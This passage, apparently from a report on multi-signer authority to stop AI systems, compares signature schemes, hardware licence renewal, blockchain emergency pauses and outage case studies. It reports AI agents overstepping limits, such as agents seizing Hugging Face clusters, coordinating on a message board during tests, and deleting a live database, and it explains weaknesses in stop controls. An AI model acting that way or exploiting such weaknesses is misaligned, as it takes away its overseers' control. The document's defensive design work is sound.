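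To adapt the policy to stop orders, a designer would replace the dollar amount with C or the number of targets. KeyNote can also express the mix that tier 2 requires:

```
Licensees:  ("lead1" || "lead2" || "lead3")
            && ("security1" || "security2")
Conditions: (app_domain == "STOP") && (@tier <= 2);
```

The two upright bars mean "or" and the two ampersands mean "and". The rule has a serious flaw because KeyNote treats a missing number as zero. If the company's program omitted the tier, an order to withdraw a model everywhere would pass as tier 0 and need only these two signatures. The same would happen if the tier arrived as the word "four", because KeyNote also treats text it can't convert to a number as zero. The checking program has to reject incomplete orders before it applies the policy.

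KeyNote can also return more than yes or no. The company's program supplies a list of possible results in order of strength, and a k-of-n rule returns the kth strongest result that the signers' authority supports. Suppose the possible results are "reject", "pause" and "stop", and an order needs two of five heads of department. One head signs in person, which supports "stop". Another is on holiday but has authorized her deputy to approve a pause, and the deputy signs. The rule then returns the second strongest result, which is "pause". The system can pause the agent straight away and stop it fully when another head signs.

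Removing a credential from a KeyNote request never makes the result more permissive, so losing one to a network fault cannot lead to approval of a payment that the complete set would have refused. Blaze and colleagues present this as a safety property, which it is for payments. But losing a valid credential for a stop order could leave a dangerous agent running, so signers need a second way to send their approvals.

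KeyNote only returns a recommendation to the program that calls it, and nothing prevents that program from ignoring it. The sample policy also doesn't add up earlier payments, so a manager could approve $499 twenty times. To prevent this, the calling program would have to keep a running total and supply it with each request, as the checking program does in its seventh step.

### Credentials that can become narrower

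The chief executive of a company with thousands of customers can't personally authorize every signer. She has to delegate, and the people she appoints may delegate further, so a credential needs limits that still apply when it is passed on.

Software updates have a similar problem, because one project may contain packages from many teams. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that each delegated role has its own trusted keys, a required number of signatures and a pattern that describes the files it covers. A stop system could give European incident leads a role that requires two signatures and covers every customer whose record begins with "europe/". The Update Framework requires a program to check the file against the pattern of every role in the delegation chain. The European leads could then appoint deputies, but a deputy's credential for "america/" would fail because the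 leads never had that authority.

SPKI gets the same result by keeping only what two permissions have in common. If a regional head may stop any European customer and gives a deputy permission to stop customer 4471 anywhere, the deputy may stop that customer only in Europe. The same rule applies to time, so if a permission valid from 14:00 to 18:00 is passed on as valid from 15:00 to 20:00, it works only from 15:00 to 18:00.

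SPKI extends this to quorums. Ellison describes combining the approvals of k people by keeping only the permissions and dates they all share. If one incident lead may stop an AI system for customers in Europe and another may stop it for customers in Germany, together they can stop it only for customers in Germany. This is a sensible default because otherwise two people with limited authority could jointly issue a broader order than either could alone.

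Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, are tokens that a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The issuer starts with a secret key and computes a code from the key and the token's name. To add a condition such as "customer 4471 only", the holder puts the current code and the condition through a one-way function (a calculation that nobody can practically reverse) to get a new code. The holder then passes on the conditions and the new code, but not the old one. The recipient can add more conditions but can't remove any, because that would require an earlier code. The issuer can check the token by recomputing the codes from the secret key and comparing the last one with the code on the token.

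At 2 a.m., an incident lead could add conditions to a macaroon to give an engineer a token that authorizes a stop only for customer 4471 and expires at 6 a.m. The lead's own token keeps its full authority, so anyone who steals it can do everything the lead can. A macaroon also requires every condition to hold, which makes it easy to require approval from two named people but awkward to require it from any two of five. A company could add a single condition that a separate approval service must confirm, and have that service count the approvals.

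### Changing who may sign

A quorum rule gives little protection if the signers it constrains can change it. If any two tier-2 signers could edit the policy, they could lower the requirement from 2-of-5 to 1-of-5, and each could then act alone.

In one of Ellison's examples, any three of seven keys can authorize an ordinary action, but changing the list of keys takes five. Three corrupt signers could therefore misuse the system but could not expel the other four, and any five could replace a signer who had lost her key. However, any three signers can also block every change to the list. The sample policy gives policy changes the same protection by requiring seven of the nine tier-4 signers.

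The Update Framework requires a new list of its most powerful keys to be signed by a quorum from the old list and a quorum from the new one. The old signers' approval shows that the change is legitimate, while the new signers' shows that enough of them have working keys, so a typing error can't leave a company with signers who can't sign. Each list must also have a version number exactly one higher than the last, which prevents an attacker who finds an old list from using it to restore a dismissed engineer's signing authority.

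A stolen key needs a faster response. Ellison suggests a phone desk, staffed day and night, that can cancel a key but not issue a new one. An attacker who fooled the desk could remove signers, which might delay a stop, but could not add a signer of his own.

### Separate signatures or one joint signature

The order for customer 4471 carries two separate signatures, so anyone who checks it can see who approved it. FROST, which RFC 9591 specified in 2024, lets a group produce one joint signature instead. Each signer holds a share of one signing key, and nobody needs to hold the whole key. In the first round, each participating signer generates secret random numbers and publishes commitments to them. In the second, each signer uses those numbers and their key share to compute part of the signature. A coordinator then adds the parts together to form the joint signature.

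The result looks like one person's signature. Someone who checks it against the group's public key can tell that enough shareholders took part, but not which ones or how many the group requires. The coordinator knows who took part and can keep a record, but the signature doesn't prove that the record is right.

This secrecy is mostly a drawback for a graded stop order, because the checking program couldn't use the joint signature to confirm that one approval came from security or to apply a limit to each signer. A company could give incident leads and security staff separate group keys and require a signature from each group, but it would still need another way to apply the individual limits.

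Changing the quorum also takes more work with FROST. With separate signatures, the company changes a number in its policy, obtains the seven required approvals and sends the new policy to the programs that check orders. Its signers keep their keys. With FROST, moving from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5 means giving the signers new shares. If the group keeps its public key, any two signers who secretly kept their old shares can still sign together. If it creates a new key, the company has to update every program that checks orders to accept the new key and reject the old one.

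A joint signature suits an order sent outside the company to a machine that can check only one signature, or an order whose signers have reason to fear retaliation. Inside a company, separate signatures seem better because they show who approved the order, which the company will want to know afterwards. They also take up little space, since even the widest order in the sample policy needs only five.

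### What cloud approval services cover

Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced multi-party approval, a commercial version of k-of-n approval, in June 2025. A customer creates an approval team and sets how many members must agree. AWS decides which operations a team can protect. At launch, the service covered access to a type of backup vault that AWS keeps apart from the customer's ordinary accounts. If an attacker takes over the main account, the team can allow a clean account to reach the backups.

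The quorum is set for each team, so it can vary by resource only if the customer assigns different teams to different resources. For example, a customer can require four approvals from the team assigned to its payroll backups and two from the team assigned to its test data. But the customer makes that choice in advance. Unlike the checking program in its first five steps, the service doesn't work out how much a particular request would affect and select a team accordingly.

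A company could write a small program that performs those steps and sends each order to the right team. The company would still have to build the stop mechanism, because the operations AWS protected at launch did not include halting an AI agent. It would also have to decide what happens when too few people answer. If a stop order lapses, the agent keeps running, whereas a request to open a backup can often lapse and be made again in the morning.

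### Hardware that needs permission to keep running

Under every order described so far, a system keeps running until enough people agree to stop it. The reverse is to let the system run for a limited time, after which it stops unless enough people renew its permission. Some proposals for controlling AI chips work this way. The chip checks for a current licence and does not run without one.

If renewal needs k of n approvals, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the system. The same number would block an ordinary stop order that needs k approvals. With 5-of-7 renewal, three refusals stop the system, so requiring more approvals for renewal makes stopping easier. A designer who wants a stop to need five people should require only three of seven approvals for renewal. In general, if a stop should need s refusals, the renewal quorum should be n − s + 1.

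A signer who doesn't answer has the same effect as one who refuses, so a system can stop because three signers are on holiday. If each of the seven signers independently misses 5% of renewals, the chance that at least three miss the same one is about 0.38%. The more often the permission needs renewing, the more often this will happen in a year. The figures in the table are for a case where the need for a stop arises at a random moment and three signers refuse the next renewal.

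| Renewal | Average wait before the system stops | Longest wait | Accidental stops per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 33 |
| Every day | 12 hours | 1 day | 1.4 |
| Every week | 3.5 days | 1 week | 0.2 |

None of these options is attractive. OpenAI's agents took over several Hugging Face clusters in less than 13 hours, so daily renewal might have stopped them just as they finished. Hourly renewal would have been quick enough, but no group of seven people will approve something every hour of the year, and missed renewals would shut the system down by accident about every eleven days. A 4-of-7 rule would reduce accidental stops under daily renewal to about one in fourteen years, but four people would then have to refuse renewal to stop the system.

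Certificate designers have long had to choose this kind of interval. SPKI allows "timed revalidation", in which a certificate works only alongside a recent statement that it is still valid. Ellison advises issuers to decide how long they can let others act on a statement the issuer already knows is false. For commercial certificates, he expects this to depend mostly on the money at risk. For AI hardware, the equivalent of money at risk is the harm a system could do between the decision to stop it and the end of its permission.

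A designer can avoid asking people for hourly approval by splitting the work between people and an automated service. The Update Framework has an automated process that frequently signs a short statement about which files are current. Its key has to stay online, where it is easier to steal, so the specification lets that key authorize very little. Similarly, five of seven signers could approve a week of operation, and an automated service could issue hourly permissions within that week. Incident responders could tell the service to withhold the next permission, which would stop the hardware within an hour. Someone who stole the service's key could keep the hardware running only until the week ended.

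The hardware also has to detect expired permissions. If a chip relies on its own clock, an owner who can set the clock back can keep using last week's licence. SPKI's one-time revalidation avoids this by having the chip send a fresh random number with each request. The signed reply must contain the same number, so a reply from last week would not match. The chip therefore needs a connection for every request.

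That connection is a weakness that ordinary stop orders don't have. Ellison warns that if certificates remain valid until a cancellation notice arrives, an attacker can keep a cancelled certificate in use by blocking the notice. When permission has to be renewed, blocking the renewal messages ends it. Anyone who can cut the network to a data centre can therefore stop its chips without stealing a key or persuading a signer.

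Withholding a licence renewal is also poorly suited to narrow stops. Licences for each data centre could support a regional stop but not an order against customer 4471, because customers share chips. If an operator let chips run for two more days after a missed renewal to give hospitals time to switch to a fallback, a dangerous agent on the same chips could also run for those two days.

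## Emergency pauses in blockchain protocols: reach, signers and duration

Blockchain protocols, which are programs that hold and move money on a shared public ledger, are useful evidence because many publish who may stop what, often including the number of signers required. Anyone can also look up how much an attacker took before a pause took effect.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts these emergency powers by scope and by authority, meaning who can trigger them. The authority can be a signer set, which is a fixed group of keyholders; a delegated body, which is a council with a limited mandate; or a governance process, which is a vote or another decision by the whole community. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each combination.

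| Scope | Signer set | Delegated body | Governance process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network (a whole blockchain) | BNB Chain halts during a $570 million theft (2022) | Poly Network's validators coordinate a response (2021) | Ethereum's users adopt new rules to undo a theft (2016) |
| Asset (one token) | Tether freezes $182 million of its tokens (2026) | A Gnosis board halts outflows of major tokens (2025) | Yearn approves the destruction of stolen tokens (2025) |
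| Protocol (one application) | Beanstalk shuts down (2022) | Aave's guardians can pause the whole lending service | MakerDAO's shutdown module, since withdrawn |
| Module (one feature) | Compound pauses its price feed (2021) | Aave's emergency administrators can pause one pool | MakerDAO votes to pause one exchange feature (2023) |
| Account | Sonic freezes suspected attackers' accounts (2025) | StakeWise takes back $20.7 million (2025) | Sui votes to recover $162 million (2025) |

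Wider stops do not generally need more demanding authorization, since both wide and narrow stops have been authorized by strict and by lenient procedures. Small groups have halted entire blockchains, while one of the most demanding votes concerned two accounts. In May 2025 an attacker stole $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators froze $162 million by refusing to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses. Taking the money back required a community vote, which passed with 90.9% of the voting stake in favor. The freeze and the seizure covered the same two accounts, but only the seizure changed who owned the money.

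The grid lists examples and does not count rules, so it can't show how often a single protocol raises its quorum as scope widens. Finding that out requires reading the protocols' own documents.

### How quickly each kind of group acts

Elem and Talmon started with 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They excluded ten economic collapses ($61.8 billion) that no pause could have prevented and 94 cases, such as phishing, where nobody could have intervened. The remaining 601 technical attacks cost $9.6 billion. Somebody used an emergency power in 130 of them, about one in five, but those 130 account for 78% of the losses.

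For a closer comparison, Elem and Talmon picked 52 interventions whose timing, scope, authority and outcome they could verify from incident reports and forum discussions.

| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average containment success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
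| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

"Containment success" seems to be the share of the money saved, since Cetus scores 73% and the validators froze $162 million of the $220 million. This measure misleadingly makes the slowest groups look the most successful, because in several of the five governance cases someone else had already frozen the money and the vote only decided what to do with it. Elem and Talmon acknowledge this, and they moved two cases out of the governance category after a reviewer questioned the figure. Nine delegated cases are also too few to show that a council would do better than a keyholder facing the same attack.

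The difference in speed is more believable, because getting more people to agree takes time. But these times are measured from the first credible alert, so they leave out the period before anyone noticed the attack. Nobody detected the 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge for six days, and a faster quorum would have saved nothing in that time.

Fewer than 50 of the 601 attacks caused about 80% of the losses. A protocol could pause promptly in nine small incidents and still lose most of its money in the tenth, so a designer should care more about whether signers would respond during the worst attack than about their average response time.

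Narrow stops worked about as well as wide ones. Interventions on accounts or single features saved 43.5% on average and took a median of 90 minutes, while those on whole applications or blockchains saved 40.4% and took 114 minutes. Teams may choose a narrow stop when the attack is narrow, so this doesn't prove that narrowing a stop leaves it equally effective. A narrow stop can also miss an address the attacker is able to use. In November 2025 Sonic froze suspected attackers' accounts within two hours, but the attacker used signed approvals to move money through an address that Sonic had not frozen, and 78.5% of the funds were lost.

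### The price of having a stop power

Elem and Talmon also propose a formula for choosing an arrangement. In words, it is:

expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over possible attacks, of chance × (time to contain × loss per minute + disruption)

The standing cost is what a protocol loses because users distrust anyone who can freeze their money, even if that power is never used. Suppose a protocol has a 10% chance each year of an attack that takes $100,000 a minute (these figures are invented). The expected annual loss from delay is $300,000 if a signer set needs 30 minutes to pause the protocol, and $750,000 if a council needs 75 minutes. The council is the better choice if users' extra trust in it is worth more than $450,000 a year. With a three-day vote, the expected loss would be $43.2 million, or less if the money ran out before the vote ended.

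Unlike the earlier loss formula, this one has no term for the chance of a wrongful stop and counts disruption only when there is a real attack, so designers can't use it to decide how many signers to require.

It also assumes that a halt costs the same whether it lasts an hour or a week. The suggested calculation puts the cost of halting a blockchain that handles $1.44 billion a day at $1 million, the value of one minute's trading, before an adjustment for the community's attitude. A fixed cost is doubtful for a blockchain and plainly wrong for a hospital, where the backlog grows as the halt continues.

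The standing cost is even harder to measure. Elem and Talmon estimate it from a protocol's market value, a discount for distrust, and the tone of posts about emergency powers. A program scored 271 posts from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable), and the average was +0.028, almost neutral. More than half of the posts came from general Twitter discussions rather than discussions of a particular incident. The posts show that opinions differ, but they do not test the formula's assumption that approval lowers the cost. Elem and Talmon recommend using these costs to structure a decision, not as quantities anyone can estimate with confidence.

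### What raises the quorum in practice

The protocols' own rules show what their designers thought deserved more signatures.

| System | Lower requirement | Higher requirement | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKsync | 3 of 8 can freeze it for 12 hours | 6 of 8 can freeze it for 7 days | Duration |
| Arbitrum | 7 of 12 can change the code after a delay | 9 of 12 can change it at once | Notice to users |
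| Lido's earlier pause | 3 of 6 can pause withdrawals for 11 days | 5 of 6 can seek an extension when voting is blocked | Duration |
| Cosmos SDK | An account can disable listed types of transaction | An account with a stronger permission can disable all types | Scope |
| Maple | Either of two roles can pause one contract | Either of the same two roles can pause everything | Nothing |

Only the Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for building blockchains, requires more authority for a broader pause, in the form of a stronger permission rather than more people. An account with the lowest of its three permission levels can disable or re-enable only the types of transaction on its list. The middle level covers all types, and the highest also lets the account give permissions to others. These accounts resemble an engineer's scoped credential for ending sessions. The lowest level suits a team that runs one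 feature, but a thief with one middle-level key could disable every type of transaction, unless the blockchain requires several people to operate that account.

A narrow permission can also leave out the function where a fault occurs. According to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), a group of four to six people can pause four functions of the lending service Compound, including borrowing and transfers. Compound's early backers had no special power to step in when a faulty proposal put 280,000 Compound tokens at risk of going to the wrong people. A designer who lists in advance what each signer can stop has to predict where faults will occur.

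Arbitrum DAO describes a council of twelve. Nine members can change the network's code immediately, whereas seven can do so only after waiting periods of three, seven and three days. The wait gives users time to leave if they dislike the change, but it makes the seven-member route useless in an emergency. A planned withdrawal of an AI model could work the same way, with fewer signatures required if customers get two weeks' notice.

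Maple's *Emergency Pause* lets the same two roles stop either the whole lending protocol or a single contract. Aave's guardians can also pause one market or everything. After the November 2025 attack on the exchange Balancer, the security firm Hypernative asked for power to pause individual pools of money on Balancer's newest version and, in the worst case, the entire vault behind them. These designs rely on the people in charge to choose the smallest stop that will work.

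### Stops that need more signers to last

A time limit can also restrict a stop power, as it does when a securities regulator suspends trading. A small group can then act quickly without deciding how long the stop lasts.

The clearest example is ZKsync, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Under ZKsync's *Schedule 3*, three of eight council members can start a 12-hour freeze, and six can start a seven-day one. When OpenZeppelin (2024) reviewed the code, both freezes stopped all the connected chains and the bridge that carries assets to and from Ethereum, so the extra signatures affected only how long the freeze could last.

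If each member has a 70% chance of answering promptly, at least three of the eight will do so 98.9% of the time, but at least six will do so only 55.2% of the time. The short freeze gives the council up to 12 hours to reach the others. If that raises each member's chance of answering to 95%, at least six will answer 99.4% of the time. Members have committed to respond within six hours, which is half the maximum length of the freeze.

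The ZKsync Security Council (2026) proposed cutting its membership from twelve to eight. The proposal kept most quorums at the same percentage, so nine of twelve became six of eight. It left the short freeze at three signatures, on the view that a minimum number of people should have to take part whatever the council's size. If each member independently has a 70% chance of answering, the cut raises the chance that fewer than three answer from 0.02% to 1.1%. A company that shrinks its pool of signers without lowering the number of signatures required also makes late stops more likely.

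ZKsync also requires six signatures to lift a freeze. This protects users if somebody tries to restart the network before the fault is gone. But if three members start a freeze wrongly and refuse to lift it, the other five can't overrule them, and the network stays frozen for the full 12 hours.

Lido, a service through which people earn rewards for helping to secure Ethereum, more strictly separates the power to start a pause from the power to end it. According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, three of six committee members could pause withdrawals once, for 11 days. Only a vote of the DAO, the organization of Lido's token holders, could end the pause early. A committee with a quorum of five of six can extend a pause beyond its fixed term, but only while the protocol's governance is outside its normal state, which can happen when users challenge a DAO decision and voting slows down.

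The pause has to outlast the DAO's vote, or the service would reopen with the fault still in it. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* set the pause at twice the DAO's reaction time plus one day, which came to 11 days because a vote took five. Under Lido's newer mechanism, CircuitBreaker, the pause lasts 21 days because users can now delay decisions. Four Pillars, a research firm, counts two five-day votes (in case the first fails to draw enough voters), a four-day delay for objections and a week for analysis.

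Under Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, each committee can pause a given contract only once before the DAO has to authorize it again, but pausing one contract doesn't affect its authority to pause the others. Under the older design, *GateSeal*, pausing any contract used up the committee's authority over the whole group. If the committee paused two of eight contracts and then discovered that the other six were in danger, it could not pause them.

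### When Balancer's pause rights expired

The power to pause can also expire, after which nobody can freeze the system. This reassures users who fear abuse, but it relies on someone having found every serious fault by then.

Balancer lets people trade against shared pools of tokens, and its developers gave many pools a six-month window in which they could be paused. After a hack in 2023, *Payload PR*, a proposal to Balancer's DAO, said that pausing could have prevented all the losses if every affected pool had still allowed it. Balancer then introduced a sixth version of one kind of pool, with a four-year pause window. Users could keep trading in the fifth version, but its pause window had closed and nobody could reopen that window.

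On 3 November 2025 attackers exploited a rounding error in Balancer's version-five and version-six pools. They took more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Hypernative's emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that a minute later every version-six pool that Balancer could still pause was frozen. Nobody could pause the version-five pools, and the attackers kept draining them. The security firm BlockSec found that the inability to pause also let copycats repeat the attack.

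The same flaw hit two similar kinds of pool on the same day, and the main difference in the response was whether a pause right still existed. That makes this unusually good evidence, though not a controlled experiment, since the pools held different amounts of money and the attackers chose the order. It confirms that the expiry of a pause right can leave a protocol unable to act in a real emergency, even when the people who want to stop it are awake and agree.

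Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause right expire only when a protocol has met a security milestone, such as a long period in which people paid to look for faults have found nothing serious. Lido uses a "heartbeat" instead. Each committee must send a test transaction at least once a year, and one that misses the deadline loses its authority until the DAO restores it. This removes committees that have stopped functioning, but it could take almost a year if all of a committee's members lost their keys the day after a test. Lido's rules allow test intervals as short as 30 days.

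The older Lido scheme had the opposite weakness, because somebody had to replace each pause right every year. In April 2024 the vote on a replacement finished only five days before the old right expired. If voters had rejected it or too few had voted, there would have been no quick way to pause withdrawals.

Some protocols try to limit harm by removing the permanent powers and keeping the temporary ones. BIP-883, *Emergency Safe Governance Improvements Q4 2025*, proposed lowering Balancer's emergency quorum from four of seven to three of seven so that it could react faster. The same proposal took away the emergency signers' power to disable one function for good. Thieves would need one key fewer but could do less lasting damage with the keys they stole. (The proposal calls three of seven a majority, which it is not, but it says that signers from at least two organizations would have to agree.)

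### A 30-minute stop for one region

The example ladder requires three of six signers to stop an AI service in a region. A provisional version could let any one of them stop it for 30 minutes. If two more sign within that time, the stop continues until its stated expiry; otherwise, service resumes.

The table uses the earlier rates of 70% for approving a justified stop in time and 2% for approving a wrongful one, and it allows any mix of departments.

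| | Three signatures before anything stops | One signature for 30 minutes, then three |
|---|---|---|
| A wrongful stop begins | 0.015% | 11.4% |
| A wrongful stop lasts beyond 30 minutes | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| A justified stop begins in time | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| A justified stop lasts beyond 30 minutes | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The provisional rule makes short wrongful stops much more common, but not long ones. It also makes justified stops more likely to begin, and lets them begin with the first signature instead of the third. Leaving aside the faster start, the rule is worth having if the expected harm it prevents in the half-hour is more than about 1.6 times the harm caused by a needless half-hour stop.

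#### Repeated renewal

If the same signer can renew the stop whenever it lapses, that person can keep Europe offline indefinitely with 48 orders a day, without anyone else's agreement. Limiting each signer to one order only partly fixes this, because six signers taking turns could still stop the region for three hours. Balancer's four-year pause has a similar loophole. A pause lasts at most six months after its window closes, but until then an authorized caller can lift it and impose it again in a single transaction, which resets the clock.

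A better rule limits stops by region, no matter who starts them. Once a provisional stop covering Europe has lapsed, nobody can start another there until three signers restore the power to do so. ZKsync has a similar rule. After one short freeze and one long freeze, nobody can start another until six council members, five members of a separate guardian group and three signers from its foundation approve an emergency change to the code.

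Under that protection, if an engineer stops the AI in Europe at nine because of a false alarm and a real emergency begins at eleven, a single signer can no longer order a stop. The company should ask three people to restore the single-signer power as soon as the false alarm is over, and keep a separate allowance for each region, as Lido does for each contract.

#### Lapse during a real emergency

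In the table, 7% of justified stops lapse because too few people answer. If the company requires one signature from each department, as in the sample policy, about 25% lapse. A dangerous agent would then start running again at the end of the half-hour, while the operations head was still trying to reach a lawyer.

A 30-minute window is probably too short. In a 2024 drill, Lido's committee needed 25 minutes to assemble and complete a simulated pause, and its members knew it was a drill. In Elem and Talmon's cases, delegated bodies typically took 60 to 90 minutes. Lido's rule of doubling the decision time suggests a window of two to three hours for a company whose signers take that long. Alternatively, the company could keep the 30-minute window and put more signers on call.

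The company could also reverse the default, so that the stop continues unless people lift it. Suppose a needless stop costs $200,000 an hour, while a real fault would do $2 million of harm an hour. If only one in ten such alarms is genuine, the expected harm of restarting is $200,000 an hour and the expected cost of staying stopped is $180,000, so the region should stay down, though the margin is small. If people don't respond at three in the morning, the company learns very little about whether the alarm is genuine, so their silence shouldn't decide the matter by itself. Explicit refusals should count for more. If four of the six refuse, three approvals are no longer possible and the stop can end at once.

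A partial restart may be safer than either default. When the half-hour ends, the region's models could answer questions in text but not use tools until the signers decide. OpenAI imposed a similar limit on its own models in September.

#### Damage in the first half-hour

An expiry limits harm that builds up over time, but does little if most of the harm comes at once. If Reuters' account of the 2022 Starlink shutdown is right, a half-hour cut during the attack at Beryslav could have been enough to spoil it. Stopping an agent that dispatches ambulances might also leave calls unanswered in the first minute. One signer's provisional power should therefore exclude customers who can't lose even a few minutes of service, or a second person should have to approve cutting them off. That decision should be based on C for the first 30 minutes, which may be close to C for the whole day.

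A thief can also choose when to use a stolen key. Half an hour without service may be just a nuisance to a tax adviser on a Sunday, but it may do much more harm on the evening of a filing deadline.

An AI agent may do its harm before even one signer can respond, as happened at PocketOS. Some blockchain attacks also take only a single transaction. Elem and Talmon describe a system that needs no signers. It simulates each transaction before it runs and drops any that would break one of the protocol's written rules, such as a rule that a sound account can't suddenly become liable to forced sale. The system stops only harms that someone has thought to describe, but deleting a live database is one of them.

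#### Restarting

Ending a confirmed stop early needs its own quorum. If any three of six signers could stop the service in Europe and any three could restart it, two rival groups of three could turn it off and on repeatedly. Requiring four to restart prevents this, because any group of four must include at least one of the three who wanted the stop. In general, the two quorums should add up to more than the number of signers. ZKsync's quorums of three and six, out of eight signers, meet this condition.

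One of the people approving a restart should have traced the cause of the problem and be able to explain why it won't recur. More signatures alone won't make a restart safe. OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym tests before the leaders of its response understood the agents' message board.

### Where AI services differ

A blockchain contract's code checks whether the contract is paused and, if so, rejects the transaction, wherever the request comes from. An AI service, by contrast, depends on gateways, outside programs and suppliers, so a 30-minute regional stop might take ten minutes to reach them all and still leave refunds in progress at a payment company. The 30 minutes should start when the stop takes effect, and the signers need to know what is still running before they confirm.

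Blockchain protocols can also pause in ways that protect users. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* explains that users can still withdraw their money while trading is halted. Being unable to trade is a real loss in a falling market, but users keep their money. A patient whose drug order is stuck in a paused AI agent has no similar fallback unless the hospital has built one.

Alarms are probably also clearer in blockchain protocols than in AI. When $10 million leaves a pool in one transaction, people may argue about the cause but not about whether the money has gone. An AI agent that sends many requests to an unfamiliar server may be attacking it or doing what its user asked. Signers of an AI stop order will therefore misjudge more often whether an emergency is real, so a confirmation rule that gives them time to investigate is worth more for AI than these cases suggest.

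Most importantly, Elem and Talmon's 52 cases can't show how often small groups make mistaken or abusive pauses, or how three signers compare with six, because the study started from attacks. The 2% in the table above is invented, and we can't tell from the blockchain record whether the right figure for an AI company is a tenth of that or ten times as much.

The signers also differ. ZKsync's are eight publicly named firms, some from inside the project and some from outside. The 2026 proposal would pay each of them $3,000 a month, and token holders can remove them. An AI company's signers will often be its employees, and their manager may be on the phone during the half-hour they have to decide. If two of them confirm a colleague's stop under those conditions, they may be no more independent than the nurses who check a dose after being told the answer.

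## How narrow stop authority is stretched or misused

Signers can judge a stop only by what they expect it to shut down. At Amazon, Atlassian and Cloudflare, authorized staff followed established procedures to remove or disable part of a running service and still took far more out of service than they intended. None of these cases involved stopping an AI system. Each company published an account of what went wrong.

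### A mistyped command at Amazon

On 28 February 2017, an Amazon Web Services engineer investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's file-storage service, used a standard command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2017), one of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed too many servers. The extra servers supported the index, which records where every file in the region is stored, and the system that finds space for new files. Both needed a complete restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal, and other Amazon services that relied on it also failed.

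A check in the tool is more dependable than a second engineer, who might have missed the typing error. AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and refuses any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. If the index has 100 servers and needs 80, a mistyped command can remove at most 20, whether or not anyone notices the mistake. AWS also brought forward its plan to divide the index into smaller partitions, which limits how much one failure can affect and makes restarts quicker.

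An AI company can't use a fixed minimum in the same way, because some justified stops, such as withdrawing a model, take capacity to zero. The company could instead let extra signers override the minimum, so that one engineer couldn't cut the capacity that serves hospitals below what they need, but the five people who can withdraw a model could.

### The wrong identifiers at Atlassian

Atlassian sells software that companies use to track projects and share documents. In April 2022 it wanted to remove an old add-on from its customers' sites. A site contains all the Atlassian products that a customer uses at one web address. Atlassian (2022) explains that the team requesting the removal supplied identifiers for whole sites instead of for the add-on. The deletion program accepted both kinds without a warning. On 5 April the program deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

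Colleagues had reviewed which function the script called and how, but had not checked the identifiers. Engineers had also run it in a test environment, but those identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not show what they referred to. They then tried it on 30 real sites, where it removed only the add-on because those 30 identifiers came from an earlier, correct list.

If the engineers had taken the 30 trial sites from the final list and then checked whether customers could still log in, they would have lost 30 sites instead of 883. They would have needed to make that check themselves, because Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm when sites were deleted through a standard process. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started. By then, at its average speed, the script would have deleted about 300 sites.

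An even simpler check would have compared the type of target with the type of identifier. If a request is labeled "add-on" but its identifiers belong to sites, the program can reject it before anyone loses anything. The order to stop customer 4471 allows this check because it lists the type of scope separately from the account numbers.

Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back, because Atlassian could restore a single site but had no ready process for restoring hundreds. The company immediately blocked bulk site deletions. It also promised to test a way of undoing future deletions before carrying them out, and to delete in stages, starting with its own sites. In August 2022 it reported that it had reduced the number of services able to make such deletions. In November it described a planned control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, so that an administrator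 could ask for it back.

A suspension would still have cut off the 775 customers, but Atlassian could presumably have restored their access much sooner. An AI company can get the same protection by keeping a stopped agent's data, settings and unfinished tasks until it is sure the stop was right.

### An untested kill switch at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025 it was rushing to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The protection needed a larger memory buffer, which Cloudflare was introducing gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so staff turned it off with a kill switch designed for malfunctioning rules. No customer traffic depended on the testing tool.

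Staff had used this kill switch before and followed the usual procedure, but nobody had ever used it on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later piece of code failed when it tried to read the rule's missing result. This fault had gone unnoticed for years. Affected websites, which accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, returned errors for about 25 minutes.

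A program that assigned tiers from usage records would have put C, the cost of a wrongful stop, close to zero in this case, because the stop covered only one internal tool that no customer used. More signers would probably not have helped, since everything they knew about the tool suggested it was safe to turn off. A rehearsal on an "execute" rule could have exposed the fault. Similarly, an AI company may have used its kill switch on thousands of ordinary chats but never on an agent with twelve sub-agents, so it should test the switch on each kind of target.

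Making the change gradually would also have limited the damage. The change reached Cloudflare's whole network within about a minute, and automated alerts led the company to declare an incident two minutes later. If Cloudflare had started with 1% of its servers, monitored them separately and waited five minutes, the alerts might have come while the other 99% were still working. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies instant worldwide changes as the common factor in this outage and a longer one on 18 November. Cloudflare later reported that it now makes most internal configuration changes in stages, with health checks and automatic reversal.

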